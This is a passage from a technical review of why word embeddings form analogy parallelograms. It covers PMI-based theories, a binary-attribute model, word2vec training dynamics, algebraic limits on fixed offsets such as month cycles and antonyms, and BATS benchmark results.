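PMI(w, v) = **w** · **v** / d

This is almost Levy and Goldberg's formula, but it doesn't require a dimension for every word. In exchange, each line has a small error, which matters more for PMI because PMI is often small.

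Arora and colleagues assume that the ratio rule holds for a relation such as male to female, but with substantial noise. They then explain why this noise doesn't ruin the analogies. Every word in the vocabulary gives one noisy equation for the offset **king** − **queen**, because its dot product with the offset should match the logarithm of its ratio. Their vocabulary had 68,430 words, so vectors with 300 dimensions would give 68,430 equations for only 300 unknowns. The errors largely average out, as they do when someone measures the same length many times. The relative noise is multiplied by √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words, so it shrinks about fifteenfold in this example. This also suggests why compressed vectors can do better at analogies than the full table.

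The averaging works only if the errors do not line up with the main directions of the word vectors, which the theorem assumes. The vectors must also be reasonably spread out in every direction.

Arora and colleagues tested the model on vectors they trained on about three billion words of Wikipedia. They computed Z for 1,000 random topics, and most values were within 10% of the average. The model also predicts that a vector's squared length increases linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The correlation was 0.75 for their vectors and much weaker for word2vec and GloVe. On the standard analogy test, their vectors scored 71%, compared with 70% for skip-gram and 73% for GloVe.

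For each relation, they also calculated the shared direction that best fitted the offsets of all its pairs. The average cosine between an offset and this direction was 0.51 overall, 0.65 for common capitals and 0.35 for adjectives and adverbs. The average cosine with the next-best direction was only 0.035, so what remained of each offset looked like random noise.

These figures agree with Linzen's. If the parts of the offsets outside the shared direction are random, two offsets that each have a cosine of 0.51 with that direction have a cosine of about 0.26 with each other. That is an angle of 75 degrees, well above the 60-degree limit for a search that doesn't exclude the input words.

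The assumption of evenly spread vectors has drawn the most criticism. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that it implies unrealistic eigenvalues for the PMI table. Such a table can be written as a sum of simple patterns, and each eigenvalue gives the strength of one pattern. If PMI is the dot product of vectors with the same spread in all d directions, the table has d patterns of equal strength. For Wikipedia text, however, the eigenvalues cover a broad range.

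The vectors that Arora and colleagues trained were not perfectly even either. Their smallest singular value was 11, and the quadratic mean was 34.3. The eigenvalues correspond to the squares of the singular values, so the weakest direction had about a tenth of the average strength. That is enough for their averaging argument, which only needs the weakest direction not to be too weak. The objection is more damaging to the random-walk model, because its formula for PMI depends on a nearly constant Z.

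Korchinski and colleagues also have a deeper objection. The strongest patterns in the PMI table have recognizable meanings that correlate with analogies, which would be a strange coincidence if word vectors were scattered without regard to relations like male and female.

Allen and Hospedales also criticize the random-walk model for giving each word a single vector, whereas word2vec has separate word and context vectors. With a single set of vectors, the PMI table could not have negative eigenvalues, but tables from typical corpora do.

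### Paraphrases

In 2017, Alex Gittens, Dimitris Achlioptas and Michael Mahoney defined a word as a paraphrase of a set of words if it has the same distribution of neighbours as the whole set. For example, *king* might paraphrase the set containing *man* and *royal*. They showed that the vector of a paraphrase is the sum of the vectors of the words in the set, provided that all words are equally frequent.

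Real word frequencies instead follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are extremely common and most are rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that Gittens and his co-authors acknowledged this problem. Allen and Hospedales add that the proof assumes that skip-gram learns the probability of a neighbour given a word, which is not true when training uses random pairs.

Allen and Hospedales kept the idea of a paraphrase but dropped the assumption about frequencies. For an analogy they compare two sets of words, {king, woman} and {queen, man}. If passages that contain both *king* and *woman* have the same neighbours as passages that contain both *queen* and *man*, the sets paraphrase each other. Their theorem is

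**queen** = **king** − **man** + **woman** + error

where the error comes from three terms, calculated for each context word c and then compressed into the space of the embeddings:

- The paraphrase error is log [ p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman) ]. It is zero if c is equally likely near both pairs.
- The conditional dependence error is log [ p(king, woman | c) / (p(king | c) × p(woman | c)) ] minus the same expression for *queen* and *man*. It is zero if, near c, the words in each pair attract or repel each other equally strongly.
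- The dependence error is log [ p(king, woman) / (p(king) × p(woman)) ] minus the same expression for *queen* and *man*. It has the same value for every c, and it enters the sum with a minus sign.

As an invented example, let c be *crown*, and suppose it is 20 times as likely as usual near *king*, 25 times as likely near *queen*, and exactly as likely as usual near *man* and *woman*. The terms for *crown* then combine to give a total error of log(25 / 20), or 0.22.

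Suppose also that *king* and *woman* occur together twice as often as they would by chance, both near *crown* and in general. *Queen* and *man* occur together 2.5 times as often as they would by chance in general, but only 2.2 times as often near *crown*. Then *crown* is 20 times as likely as usual near both *king* and *woman*, and 25 × 2.2 / 2.5 = 22 times as likely near both *queen* and *man*.

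The paraphrase error is log(22 / 20) = 0.10, the conditional dependence error is log(2 / 2.2) = −0.10, and the dependence error is log(2 / 2.5) = −0.22. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.22, as before. The two pairs are fairly good paraphrases here, and most of the misfit comes from *queen* and *man* being more closely associated than *king* and *woman*.

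In an analogy, each dependence error is the difference between two similar quantities, which tend to cancel. A plain sum such as **man** + **royal** has no second pair to cancel against, and in word2vec it includes an extra log k. According to this theory, analogies should therefore fit better than sums like Vietnam + capital.

The equation is true of any four words, even *king*, *man*, *banana* and *Tuesday*, because the three errors always add up to the misfit. An explanation of analogies has to show that the errors are small for real analogies. Allen and Hospedales make the paraphrase error small by definition, since they count four words as an analogy only if the same change of context turns *man* into *king* and *woman* into *queen*. They don't explain why the analogies that people recognize meet this definition.

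Allen and Hospedales illustrated the theorem with a single analogy. Using a small Wikipedia corpus, they plotted the three errors for **king** − **man** + **woman**, and the total was smallest for *queen*. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that there is no systematic evidence that the theory holds in practice. The step from the PMI table to short vectors is also unproved for word2vec. It requires the compression to preserve sums, at least approximately. Least-squares compression preserves them exactly, but word2vec's compression is non-linear, and Allen and Hospedales assume that it preserves them closely enough.

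### Parallelograms from distances

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a parallelogram by its sides. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

which is the same as log [ p(x | y) × p(y | x) ]. It is never positive, and it is closest to zero when each word makes the other very likely.

To relate csPMI to distance, they expand the squared distance between two word vectors, |**x** − **y**|² = |**x**|² + |**y**|² − 2 **x** · **y**. If every context vector is the same positive multiple λ of its word vector, each product on the right becomes a PMI value divided by λ. After the log k terms cancel, the result is

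λ |**x** − **y**|² = −csPMI(x, y) + log [ p(x | x) × p(y | y) ]

where p(x | x) is the probability of finding x near another occurrence of itself. If this probability is the same for all the words in the analogy, the last term is constant and csPMI alone determines the distance.

The theorem therefore rests on four assumptions. The dot products must reproduce the table exactly, the word vectors and the context vectors must each span the space, each context vector must be the same multiple of its word vector, and all the words involved must be equally likely to occur near themselves. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that one offset leads from x to y in every pair of a relation if and only if

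- csPMI(x, y) is the same for every pair,
- csPMI(x₁, x₂) = csPMI(y₁, y₂) for any two pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and
- the rows of the table for the four words in any two pairs lie in one plane.

For *man*, *king*, *woman* and *queen*, this means that *man* and *king* have the same csPMI as *woman* and *queen*, and that *man* and *woman* have the same csPMI as *king* and *queen*. These two equalities make the opposite sides of the figure equal in length. Allen and Hospedales had objected to an early version that equal sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions, because the figure can bend out of its plane. The third condition rules out such bending.

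Equal opposite sides and four points in one plane are necessary for a parallelogram but not sufficient, because they also allow one other figure, in which two sides cross. Suppose *man* is at (0, 0), *king* at (3, 1), *woman* at (1, 1) and *queen* at (4, 0). Both conditions hold, but the offset from *man* to *king* is (3, 1) and the offset from *woman* to *queen* is (3, −1), so this figure is not a parallelogram.

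Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the theory on the standard analogy categories, using skip-gram vectors and Wikipedia counts. If csPMI has to be the same for every pair in a relation, accuracy should be lower where it varies more. These are six of the 14 categories:

| Category | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 0.345 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
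| Plural nouns | 0.590 | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Past tense | 1.022 | 444 | 65.1% |
| Gender | 2.897 | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Opposites | 3.003 | 49 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | 4.008 | 19 | 9.2% |

Across all 14, the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.70, or −0.57 without currencies. Accuracy also correlates with the logarithm of the median number of co-occurrences, at about 0.75, so the test can't separate the effect of unequal csPMI from the effect of rare pairs. A more direct test used random pairs of words and found a correlation of −0.50 between csPMI and the squared distance between their vectors. csPMI therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in squared distance, whereas under the theorem it would account for all of it.

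The paper partly answers the problem of exact reconstruction. Apart from the condition about the plane, a relation with s word pairs needs only s² + 2s entries of the table to be exact. For the 23 gender pairs, that is 575 entries out of billions. The errors were also smaller for frequent pairs, and most analogies that work involve such pairs.

Korchinski and colleagues cite a finding that linear analogies persist even if one removes from the corpus every sentence that contains both words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*. This is harder to reconcile with the csPMI theory, because the csPMI of *king* and *queen* depends entirely on such sentences. The ratio argument fits the finding better, because it relies on how both words relate to the whole vocabulary, and *queen* is only one context word among many thousands.

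### The premise about language

In all these theories, parallelograms come from the text. Words combine with their contexts in roughly multiplicative ways, the logarithm in PMI turns multiplication into addition, and dot products transfer this additive structure to the vectors. None of the theories explains why words and contexts combine multiplicatively in the text. Arora and colleagues assume a noisy form of the ratio rule, Allen and Hospedales include a similar requirement in their definition of an analogy, and Ethayarajh and colleagues list equalities that the counts must satisfy.

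These arguments also don't establish how many dimensions are necessary. The ratio proof requires enough for an exact fit, which is hundreds of times more than anyone uses. In the averaging argument of Arora and colleagues, the noise scales with √(d/n), so fewer dimensions mean less noise. The argument's only limit on how small d can be is a loose error term that grows as d falls.

The theories also don't predict the order in which analogies appear. Some categories become solvable with fewer dimensions than others, but a condition that a relation either meets or fails can't predict which. Korchinski and colleagues raise both questions and try to answer them with a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, that independently affect which words appear near it.

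## Which directions carry an analogy, and when are they learned?

Korchinski and colleagues base their model on psychology experiments in which people described words by listing features. The model has one word for every combination of d yes-or-no attributes, or 2ᵈ words in total. Because the attributes act independently, the ratio rule from the earlier proofs holds exactly. *King* and *queen* differ in the same single attribute as *man* and *woman*, and that attribute has the same effect in both pairs.

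The model is meant to explain four earlier findings about a table, M. Each entry in M is how often two words occur together divided by how often they would by chance, so log M is the PMI table.

- The strongest patterns in M already separate words by meaning.
- As the word vectors include more of these patterns, analogies become more accurate, and then the accuracy levels off.
- Analogies are more accurate with vectors made from log M than with vectors made from M.
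- Analogies survive the deletion of the word pairs that exemplify the relation, such as *king* and *queen*.

### A table built from attributes

Each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. If its two values are equally common, two words that share a value occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words with different values occur together 1 − s times as often. Each entry of M is the product of these factors over all the attributes.

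Suppose there are only two attributes, royal with strength 0.6 and female with strength 0.5. *King* and *queen* are both royal but differ in gender, so their entry is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. *King* and *woman* differ in both, so their entry is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| woman | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
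| queen | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

In real text, *king* and *queen* occur together far more often than they would by chance. The same would be true in the model if it included more attributes that the two words share, such as being human or being a noun.

The gender factors alone form a two-by-two table with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The top left quarter of M is this small table multiplied by 1.6, and the top right quarter is the same table multiplied by 0.4. M is therefore a Kronecker product, in which each entry of one table multiplies a whole copy of another. A third attribute would multiply copies of the whole four-word table in the same way.

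The Kronecker product reveals the table's patterns, or eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to every word. It contributes the product of two words' numbers, times its strength (the eigenvalue), to the entry for those words. The eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are the products of the small tables' eigenvectors. Each small table has two, one that gives both values of the attribute the same number and one that gives them opposite numbers. The four-word table therefore has a constant pattern, a royalty pattern, a gender pattern and a pattern for royalty times gender, with eigenvalues 4, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.2, respectively.

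Keeping the K strongest patterns and scaling each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives every word a vector of K numbers. Each pattern becomes one coordinate, or direction, of the vectors, and the dot products between vectors match the table as closely as K dimensions allow.

### The same analogy in log M and in M

Taking logarithms turns the product of the attribute factors into a sum. If r and f are +1 for a royal or female word and −1 otherwise, then for any two words

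log M = constant + 0.69 × r₁r₂ + 0.55 × f₁f₂

The first coefficient is half the logarithm of 1.6 / 0.4, and the second is half the logarithm of 1.5 / 0.5. Their square roots, 0.83 and 0.74, are the coordinates:

man = (−0.83, −0.74), woman = (−0.83, 0.74), king = (0.83, −0.74), queen = (0.83, 0.74)

King − man + woman is (0.83, 0.74), which is exactly *queen*. The constant is the same for every word, so it can't affect the analogy.

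Without the logarithm, multiplying out the two factors gives an extra term:

M = (1 + 0.6 r₁r₂)(1 + 0.5 f₁f₂) = 1 + 0.6 r₁r₂ + 0.5 f₁f₂ + 0.3 r₁f₁r₂f₂

The vectors now have a third coordinate, ±0.55, for the product of the two attributes. It is positive for *queen*, which has both attributes, and for *man*, which has neither.

| | Royal | Female | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | −0.77 | −0.71 | +0.55 |
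| woman | −0.77 | +0.71 | −0.55 |
| king | +0.77 | −0.71 | −0.55 |
| queen | +0.77 | +0.71 | +0.55 |
| king − man + woman | +0.77 | +0.71 | −1.64 |

The first two coordinates of the sum match *queen*, but the third is −1.64 instead of +0.55. The nearest word to the sum is *king*, at a distance of 1.79, followed by *woman* at 1.90 and *queen* at 2.19. Excluding the input words would hide this problem, since *queen* would be the only candidate left.

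The offsets king − man and queen − woman are about 70 degrees apart here, above the 60-degree limit for a search that allows the question words as answers. Weaker attributes would help, because the eigenvalue for the product of the two attributes is the product of their strengths, so it shrinks faster than either strength. *Queen* is closer than *king* or *woman* to the sum king − man + woman only if both strengths are below one third. More attributes would not help if the vectors kept every pattern, because the four words would share all the other attributes, which would stretch the distances between them by the same factor.

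### What each extra dimension adds

Suppose we build the vectors from log M one direction at a time, ignoring the constant. The first direction is royalty, the stronger attribute. With only that direction, *king* and *queen* are at the same point, so they tie in the search. Adding the second direction, gender, separates them and makes the analogy exact.

With raw M, the first two directions after the constant also give an exact analogy, but the next direction is the product of the two attributes, and including it breaks the analogy. Korchinski and colleagues show that this pattern holds for any number of attributes. In M, the eigenvalue for a single attribute is proportional to its strength, the eigenvalue for a pair is proportional to the product of the two strengths, and so on. If the strengths are small and nearly equal, all the single attributes come before any of the products, so analogies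 are almost perfect over a range of dimensions.

If the strengths vary widely, some products come before some attributes. For example, two attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72, so their product direction comes before an attribute with a strength of 0.3. Any K large enough to include every attribute then also includes some products. Wide variation is the realistic case, because it spreads the eigenvalues of M over a broad range, as in Wikipedia text. The random-walk model could not reproduce that range.

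Log M has no product directions, so it has at most d + 1 patterns, all made from single attributes and a constant. Once the vectors include all these patterns, every analogy in the model is exact, whatever the strengths. This accounts for the first three findings. The strongest patterns are attributes, each new pattern makes another set of analogies solvable until all are solvable, and the logarithm removes the products.

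The model also explains why some analogies appear before others. An analogy becomes solvable only when the vectors include both attributes it depends on, and weak attributes come late. In simulations with eight attributes, which give 256 words, and attribute strengths drawn at random between 0 and 1, log M reached 100% accuracy at eight dimensions. Raw M did worse and lost accuracy as the number of dimensions increased.

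Korchinski and colleagues then built vectors from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and scored them on the standard analogy test. Accuracy began to rise at a low dimension, increased at different rates for different categories, and levelled off at high dimensions. Averaged over the categories, log M gave higher accuracy than M. The model predicts these trends, but they are a fairly loose test of it, because many models could produce a curve that rises and flattens.

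The Wikipedia vectors come from log(M + 0.01) because most pairs of words in a large vocabulary never occur together, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding 0.01 keeps the logarithm from falling below −4.6. The paper's formula for accuracy allows any word in the vocabulary as the answer, including the question words. If the Wikipedia test followed that formula, it was much stricter than the usual test, which excludes the question words. Without that exclusion, Linzen's skip-gram vectors scored at most 2%.

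### Deleting *king* and *queen*

In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos reported the fourth finding, about deleted pairs. The result seems odd to anyone who assumes that a program learns about gender from sentences that mention a king and a queen together.

In the attribute model, such sentences are a tiny part of the evidence. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so deleting these pairs changes only one of the 2ᵈ entries in each row of the table. The gender pattern also depends on all the other entries.

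Korchinski and colleagues show that deleting the pairs can shift an eigenvalue by at most an amount that grows as the square root of 2ᵈ, where d is the number of attributes, while the eigenvalues for the attributes grow as 2ᵈ. With 12 attributes, these scales are roughly 64 and 4,096. The patterns therefore barely change unless two of them have nearly the same strength, in which case a small disturbance could mix them.

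They also tried the deletion on the Wikipedia table. For each category in the test, they set the entries for the matching pairs to zero and rebuilt the vectors, which reduced accuracy only slightly. At high dimensions, however, the deletion added noisy patterns that eventually broke the analogies. Zeroing the entries is milder than removing sentences from the corpus, because deleting a sentence also removes the pair's co-occurrences with the other words in it.

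In simulations with eight attributes, deleting the pairs for the strongest attribute had nearly the same effect as deleting those for the weakest. In both cases, accuracy still reached 100% at eight dimensions, even for analogies that involved the affected attribute.

### The order in which word2vec learns directions

The attribute model describes co-occurrence counts but not training. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked out how training extracts such directions from a corpus. Dhruva Karkada and Yasaman Bahri co-wrote both studies, so the two are not independent.

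Skip-gram's training objective contains a logarithm for each pair of words, which makes its progress hard to calculate. For a real pair with dot product x, training tries to reduce −log σ(x). Near x = 0, this curve is very close to a parabola:

−log σ(x) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

For a random pair, x/2 has the opposite sign. Training starts with very short vectors, whose dot products are close to zero, so the approximation is good at first. Karkada and colleagues use it throughout training.

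They simplify word2vec in two other ways. Each word has a single vector for both of its roles, and a set of weights makes every pair of words count equally. Without the weights, errors on frequent pairs would matter most. The training problem then becomes a search for vectors whose dot products match a target table with the smallest squared error. If m is the entry of M for a pair, its target is

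2(m − 1) / (m + 1)

This is close to PMI when m is near 1. For m = 2.4 it is 0.82, compared with a PMI of 0.88. But it always lies between −2 and 2, whereas PMI has no lower limit. In the four-word example, this target gives a product coordinate of only ±0.23 instead of ±0.55, and the word nearest to king − man + woman is *queen* again.

The best vectors with K numbers use the K strongest patterns of the target table. One can therefore calculate them directly from the counts, without any training. Levy and Goldberg had identified the table that skip-gram would reproduce if it had enough dimensions, but not what it learns with too few. Karkada and colleagues answer that question for their approximation, and compare several methods on two billion words of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words in the vocabulary and vectors of 200 numbers:

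| Method | Standard analogy test |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Approximation, trained | 65.1% |
| Approximation, calculated from the counts | 66.3% |
| PMI with negative values replaced by zero | 50.6% |
| PMI | 8.4% |

All of these scores exclude the question words. PMI does so badly because pairs that rarely or never occur together have extreme values, which dominate the least-squares fit. This suggests that the small constant in log(M + 0.01) matters for the Wikipedia results of Korchinski et al.

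The approximation also makes it possible to follow each direction through training. Let v be the spread of the word vectors along a pattern with eigenvalue λ. If the vectors start out lined up with the patterns, v changes at the rate

dv/dt = λv − v²

At first v is tiny, so the second term hardly matters and v grows exponentially at a rate of λ. It levels off when it reaches λ. The time it takes to reach half its final value is about

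log(λ / v₀) / λ

where v₀ is the starting value. Take two patterns with eigenvalues of 10 and 5 that both start at one millionth. The first is half grown at time 1.61, when the second has only reached 0.003 of its eventual 5. The second is half grown at time 3.08. The smaller the starting vectors, the more distinct these steps become.

Real training starts from random vectors that aren't lined up with any of the patterns. Karkada and colleagues argue that if these vectors are short enough, they line up with the strongest patterns while still tiny, then grow as described above. They don't have a complete proof of this step, but their simulations are consistent with it, even with the longer starting vectors that word2vec normally uses.

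Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Under the approximation, a curve of analogy accuracy against dimension can also be read as a curve of accuracy against training time.

### How closely word2vec follows this order

The first three directions have the same recognizable topics in real word2vec and in the approximation. The words nearest to the first are names such as *jones*, *scott* and *david*, which suggests biography. The second is close to *government* and *council*, and the third to *adjacent* and *located*. The match continues to around the 13th direction, with small changes in order. For example, both have a later direction close to *combat* and *enemy*. By the 100th, neither set is interpretable, and word2vec's 100th direction is nearest to *il*, *northern*, *di* and *worker*.

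Word2vec's directions mix slightly during training, although the theory predicts that they grow separately. To find out why, Karkada and colleagues applied the parabola and the equal weights to word2vec one at a time. The parabola hardly changed how the directions grew, while the equal weights made them grow in clean steps. Word2vec comes close to these weights by accident, because it randomly skips very frequent words and draws its random neighbours from a flattened frequency distribution.

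The order in which directions are learned depends partly on the training recipe. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that using a different set of weights in a simplified model of next-word prediction caused all the directions to be learned at the same time.

The strongest directions in word2vec represent broad topics, and neither "royal" nor "female" is among the first three. An offset such as *went* − *going* is concentrated in a handful of the stronger directions, several of which relate to history or change over time, and the rest is spread thinly over many others.

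To measure how much the offsets in a category have in common, Karkada and colleagues stacked them in a table, with one row for each word pair. Identical offsets would give the table a single pattern, while unrelated offsets would give it many patterns of similar strength. In the actual tables, one pattern stood out, almost entirely because of the average offset, and the others were as strong as one would expect from random numbers. The ratio of the strongest pattern's strength to the average strength of the patterns measures the signal relative to the noise.

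This ratio rises at first as training adds directions, because the early directions contain most of the shared offset. It falls later because the late directions mainly add differences between pairs. Categories with a higher peak ratio also had higher analogy scores.

Accuracy often stays high even after the ratio has fallen. With more dimensions, the cosine between Japan + Paris − France and *Tokyo* drops sharply, but all the other words move apart too, so *Tokyo* is still the nearest. Accuracy can therefore be high in 200 or 300 dimensions even when the parallelograms are poor. This is consistent with the vectors that Arora and colleagues trained, in which the offsets only partly share a direction. The number of dimensions that gives the best accuracy also need not be the one where the parallelogram rule fits best.

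Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a similar rise and fall for a different kind of network. Theirs is a two-layer linear network trained on labelled examples that vary in shape and colour, two yes-or-no concepts. They compare the offset from circle to square among red shapes with the same offset among blue ones. As in the four-word example, there is a direction for shape, one for colour and one for their product. If ν is the strength of the product direction divided by that of the shape direction, the cosine between the two offsets is

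(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

For royalty in raw M, this gives (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33, the cosine of the 70-degree angle found earlier. During training, the cosine can rise while the shape direction grows faster than the product, then fall as the product catches up. Its final value depends on how strong the product is in both the inputs and the labels, and is 1 if either contains no product.

Yang and colleagues also measured a deep image network in which the cosine rose, fell, and then settled well below 1. Their equations show that a rise and fall in the alignment of offsets isn't unique to word counts, though they don't describe word2vec, which has no labels of this kind.

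### Where yes-or-no attributes are unrealistic

No language has a word for every combination of attributes. With 12 binary attributes, the model would need 4,096 words, including one for a female banana. Korchinski and colleagues therefore deleted 85% of the words at random, which removed more than 97% of the table, and slightly disturbed the remaining entries. Analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions. According to their calculation, the patterns survive as long as there are many more words than attributes.

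But random deletion leaves the attributes uncorrelated, and the gaps in a real vocabulary are not random. Nearly every royal word also refers to a human, for example, so those two attributes are correlated. The calculation depends on uncorrelated attributes, so it is weaker evidence about real vocabularies than the size of the deletion suggests.

The model still works when an attribute's values are not equally common. For example, royal words are much rarer than other words, which adds terms to log M that each depend on a single word. These terms shift the vectors, but the analogies remain exact. In an extension of the model, an attribute can also be neutral, as gender is for *banana*. The direction from male to female keeps at least approximately the same strength, and a weaker direction separates the neutral words from the gendered ones.

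Attributes don't fully determine the contexts of real words, so Korchinski and colleagues also multiplied the table's entries by random factors. Even when a typical entry was wrong by a factor of nearly three, accuracy with log M remained excellent if the number of dimensions was suitable. Using too many dimensions added patterns that were only noise. Analogies begin to fail at about 2^(d/2) / σ dimensions, where d is the number of attributes and σ is the size of the noise in log M. With eight attributes and σ = 1, this is 16 dimensions.

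This test assumes that each pair of words has an independent error, but real errors are often correlated, which makes them harder to average out. For example, mentions of *Martin Luther King* affect the entries for *king* with *Martin*, *Luther*, *civil*, *rights* and many other words. Korchinski and colleagues list words with several meanings, such as *bank*, among their model's omissions.

Another omission is hierarchy, where an attribute applies only to some words. For example, whether something is a mammal matters only if it is an animal. The assumption that attributes act independently also implies that an attribute always gives the same offset. This is hard to reconcile with Rogers and colleagues' finding that *re-* produced different offsets for different verbs. Some concepts don't divide naturally into yes-or-no attributes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model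 representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) discusses one example, the months of the year, whose vectors form a circle.

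## Which relations cannot be a fixed offset?

The attribute model does not cover cycles, such as the months of the year, or hierarchies, such as animal, mammal and dog. Simple algebra shows that no set of vectors can give these relations a shared offset, so better training would not make them obey the parallelogram rule.

### When the algebra forbids an offset

Suppose that a relation has an exact offset **v**, so that **b** = **a** + **v** for every pair of related words. *Hot* is the opposite of *cold*, and *cold* is the opposite of *hot*, which gives two equations:

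**cold** = **hot** + **v**

**hot** = **cold** + **v**

If adding a fixed offset **v** turns a word's vector into its antonym's, then **cold** = **hot** + **v** and **hot** = **cold** + **v**. Substituting the first equation into the second gives **hot** = **hot** + 2**v**, so **v** must be zero and *hot* and *cold* must have the same vector. The same goes for synonyms and any other symmetric relation.

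A relation that forms a cycle cannot be a fixed offset unless everything in the cycle has the same vector. Suppose adding **v** to any month's vector gives the next month's. Twelve additions lead from January back to January, so 12**v** = 0. Then **v** = 0, and all twelve months have the same vector. The same argument applies to a cycle of n steps, where n**v** = 0.

When many words share one answer, a fixed offset **v** can be nonzero, but those words must have the same vector. Mexico and Chile both have Spanish as their language, so **Mexico** + **v** = **Spanish** = **Chile** + **v**, and therefore **Mexico** = **Chile**. Likewise, if one word has several answers, those answers must have the same vector.

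A hierarchical relation such as "is a kind of" cannot be a fixed offset, for two reasons. Dogs and cats are both mammals, so *dog* and *cat* would need the same vector. The relation is also transitive. A dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so a dog is an animal. *Animal* would then be both one offset and two offsets away from *dog*, which is possible only if the offset is zero.

Relations that pair each word with exactly one other, like countries and capitals, have none of these problems. The additive mechanism that Jack Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 works on such relations. The proofs also don't apply when a transformer's later layers transform the sum, so adding a single vector can make a model produce antonyms for many words.

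### The month circle

Suppose that the twelve months lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with January at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5), March at (0.5, 0.87) and April at (0, 1). "Next month" is then a 30-degree rotation, which moves any point (x, y) to

(0.87x − 0.5y, 0.5x + 0.87y)

This formula works for all twelve months, but it multiplies the coordinates by a matrix instead of adding a fixed offset. The offset from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), and the offset from July to August is the opposite, (0.13, −0.5). The offsets for all twelve pairs average to zero.

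A nearest-neighbour search still gets some of these questions right. For "January is to February as April is to what", the sum is (−0.13, 1.5), which points 5 degrees past April. April is the nearest month, but the search excludes it because it is in the question. May is 25 degrees away and March is 35, so the search correctly returns May. If the question uses May instead of April, the sum points 5 degrees short of May, and the search returns April instead of June.

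With January and February as the example pair, the search succeeds for February, March, April and November. It fails for May through October, and it can't succeed for December because it excludes January as an answer. If only months are candidates, the score is 4 out of 11, or 36%, even though the relation has no common offset.

The search can help antonyms in a different way. They occur in similar contexts, so the search may return *dirty* because it is a close neighbour of *clean*, as happened with plurals in Linzen's tests. A list of pairs that always puts the pleasant word first can also hide the symmetry. *Dirty* − *clean* and *sad* − *happy* might share a direction from good to bad, but adding it to *dirty* would lead further from *clean*.

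A fixed offset cannot fit a many-to-one relation exactly, but the error can be small. The offsets from Mexico and Chile to Spanish differ by exactly as much as the vectors for Mexico and Chile do. If countries that share a language lie close together, the nearest-neighbor search may still return Spanish.

### Forty relations in a balanced test

*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) tested a much wider range of relations than the standard test covers. Its Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, has 99,200 questions about 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each relation. The relations fall into four groups of ten: inflection (the grammatical forms of a word), word formation with prefixes and suffixes, dictionary relations such as antonymy, and encyclopedic facts.

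The two grammatical groups in BATS exclude words that can be more than one part of speech, such as *walks*, and use the most frequent of the remaining pairs. When a question has several good answers, BATS accepts any of them, so both *mammal* and *canine* are correct for *dog*.

These scores are for vectors made by compressing a PMI table to 1,000 columns, with a window of three words. Each average is over the ten scores in its group.

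| Group | Average | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 45% | *student, students* and *follow, following* (71%) | *following, follows* (20%) |
| Encyclopedic | 20% | *Athens, Greece* (77%) | *fox, den* (0%) |
| Dictionary relations | 11% | *up, down* (33%) | *player, team* (0%) |
| Word formation | 10% | *create, recreate* (24%) | *life, lifeless* (0%) |

The overall average was 22.1%. GloVe vectors reached 28.5%, although they scored 80.4% on the standard test.

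The scores for the encyclopedic group are mostly consistent with the algebra. Capitals are one-to-one and scored 77%. Scores were much lower for relations where many words share an answer, such as countries and languages (28%), British cities and counties (18%), things and colours (18%), and famous people and nationalities (10%).

But the algebra can only rule out an exact offset, and many relations that could have one also did badly. The nearly one-to-one relations that pair *cat* with *kitten* and *provide* with *provider* each scored 2%. Rare words explain some of the failures in word formation, including *lifeless*. They don't explain the result for *provider*, because the words in that category are about as frequent as those in the male and female category, which scored 25%.

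Binary antonyms such as *up* and *down*, which are symmetric, scored highest among the dictionary relations, and even scored higher than male and female pairs. Gladkova and colleagues note that binary antonyms should be the most obvious choice in the space, which suggests that the search finds them because they are close neighbours.

Even for the successful inflections, the offset is not exactly fixed. If adding one fixed offset to *follow* gave *following* and adding another gave *follows*, the difference between the two offsets would lead exactly from *following* to *follows*. The two simple steps scored 71% and 37%, but the step from *following* to *follows* scored only 20%.

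The individual scores depend heavily on the settings. In pilot experiments, changing how the compression weights its dimensions changed the scores for some categories by 40–50%. About half the relations did best with more than 1,000 dimensions, while 40% did best with fewer. Still, the same relations were easy or hard for GloVe and for the count-based vectors, so the overall pattern probably isn't peculiar to one method.

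### A circle from the counts

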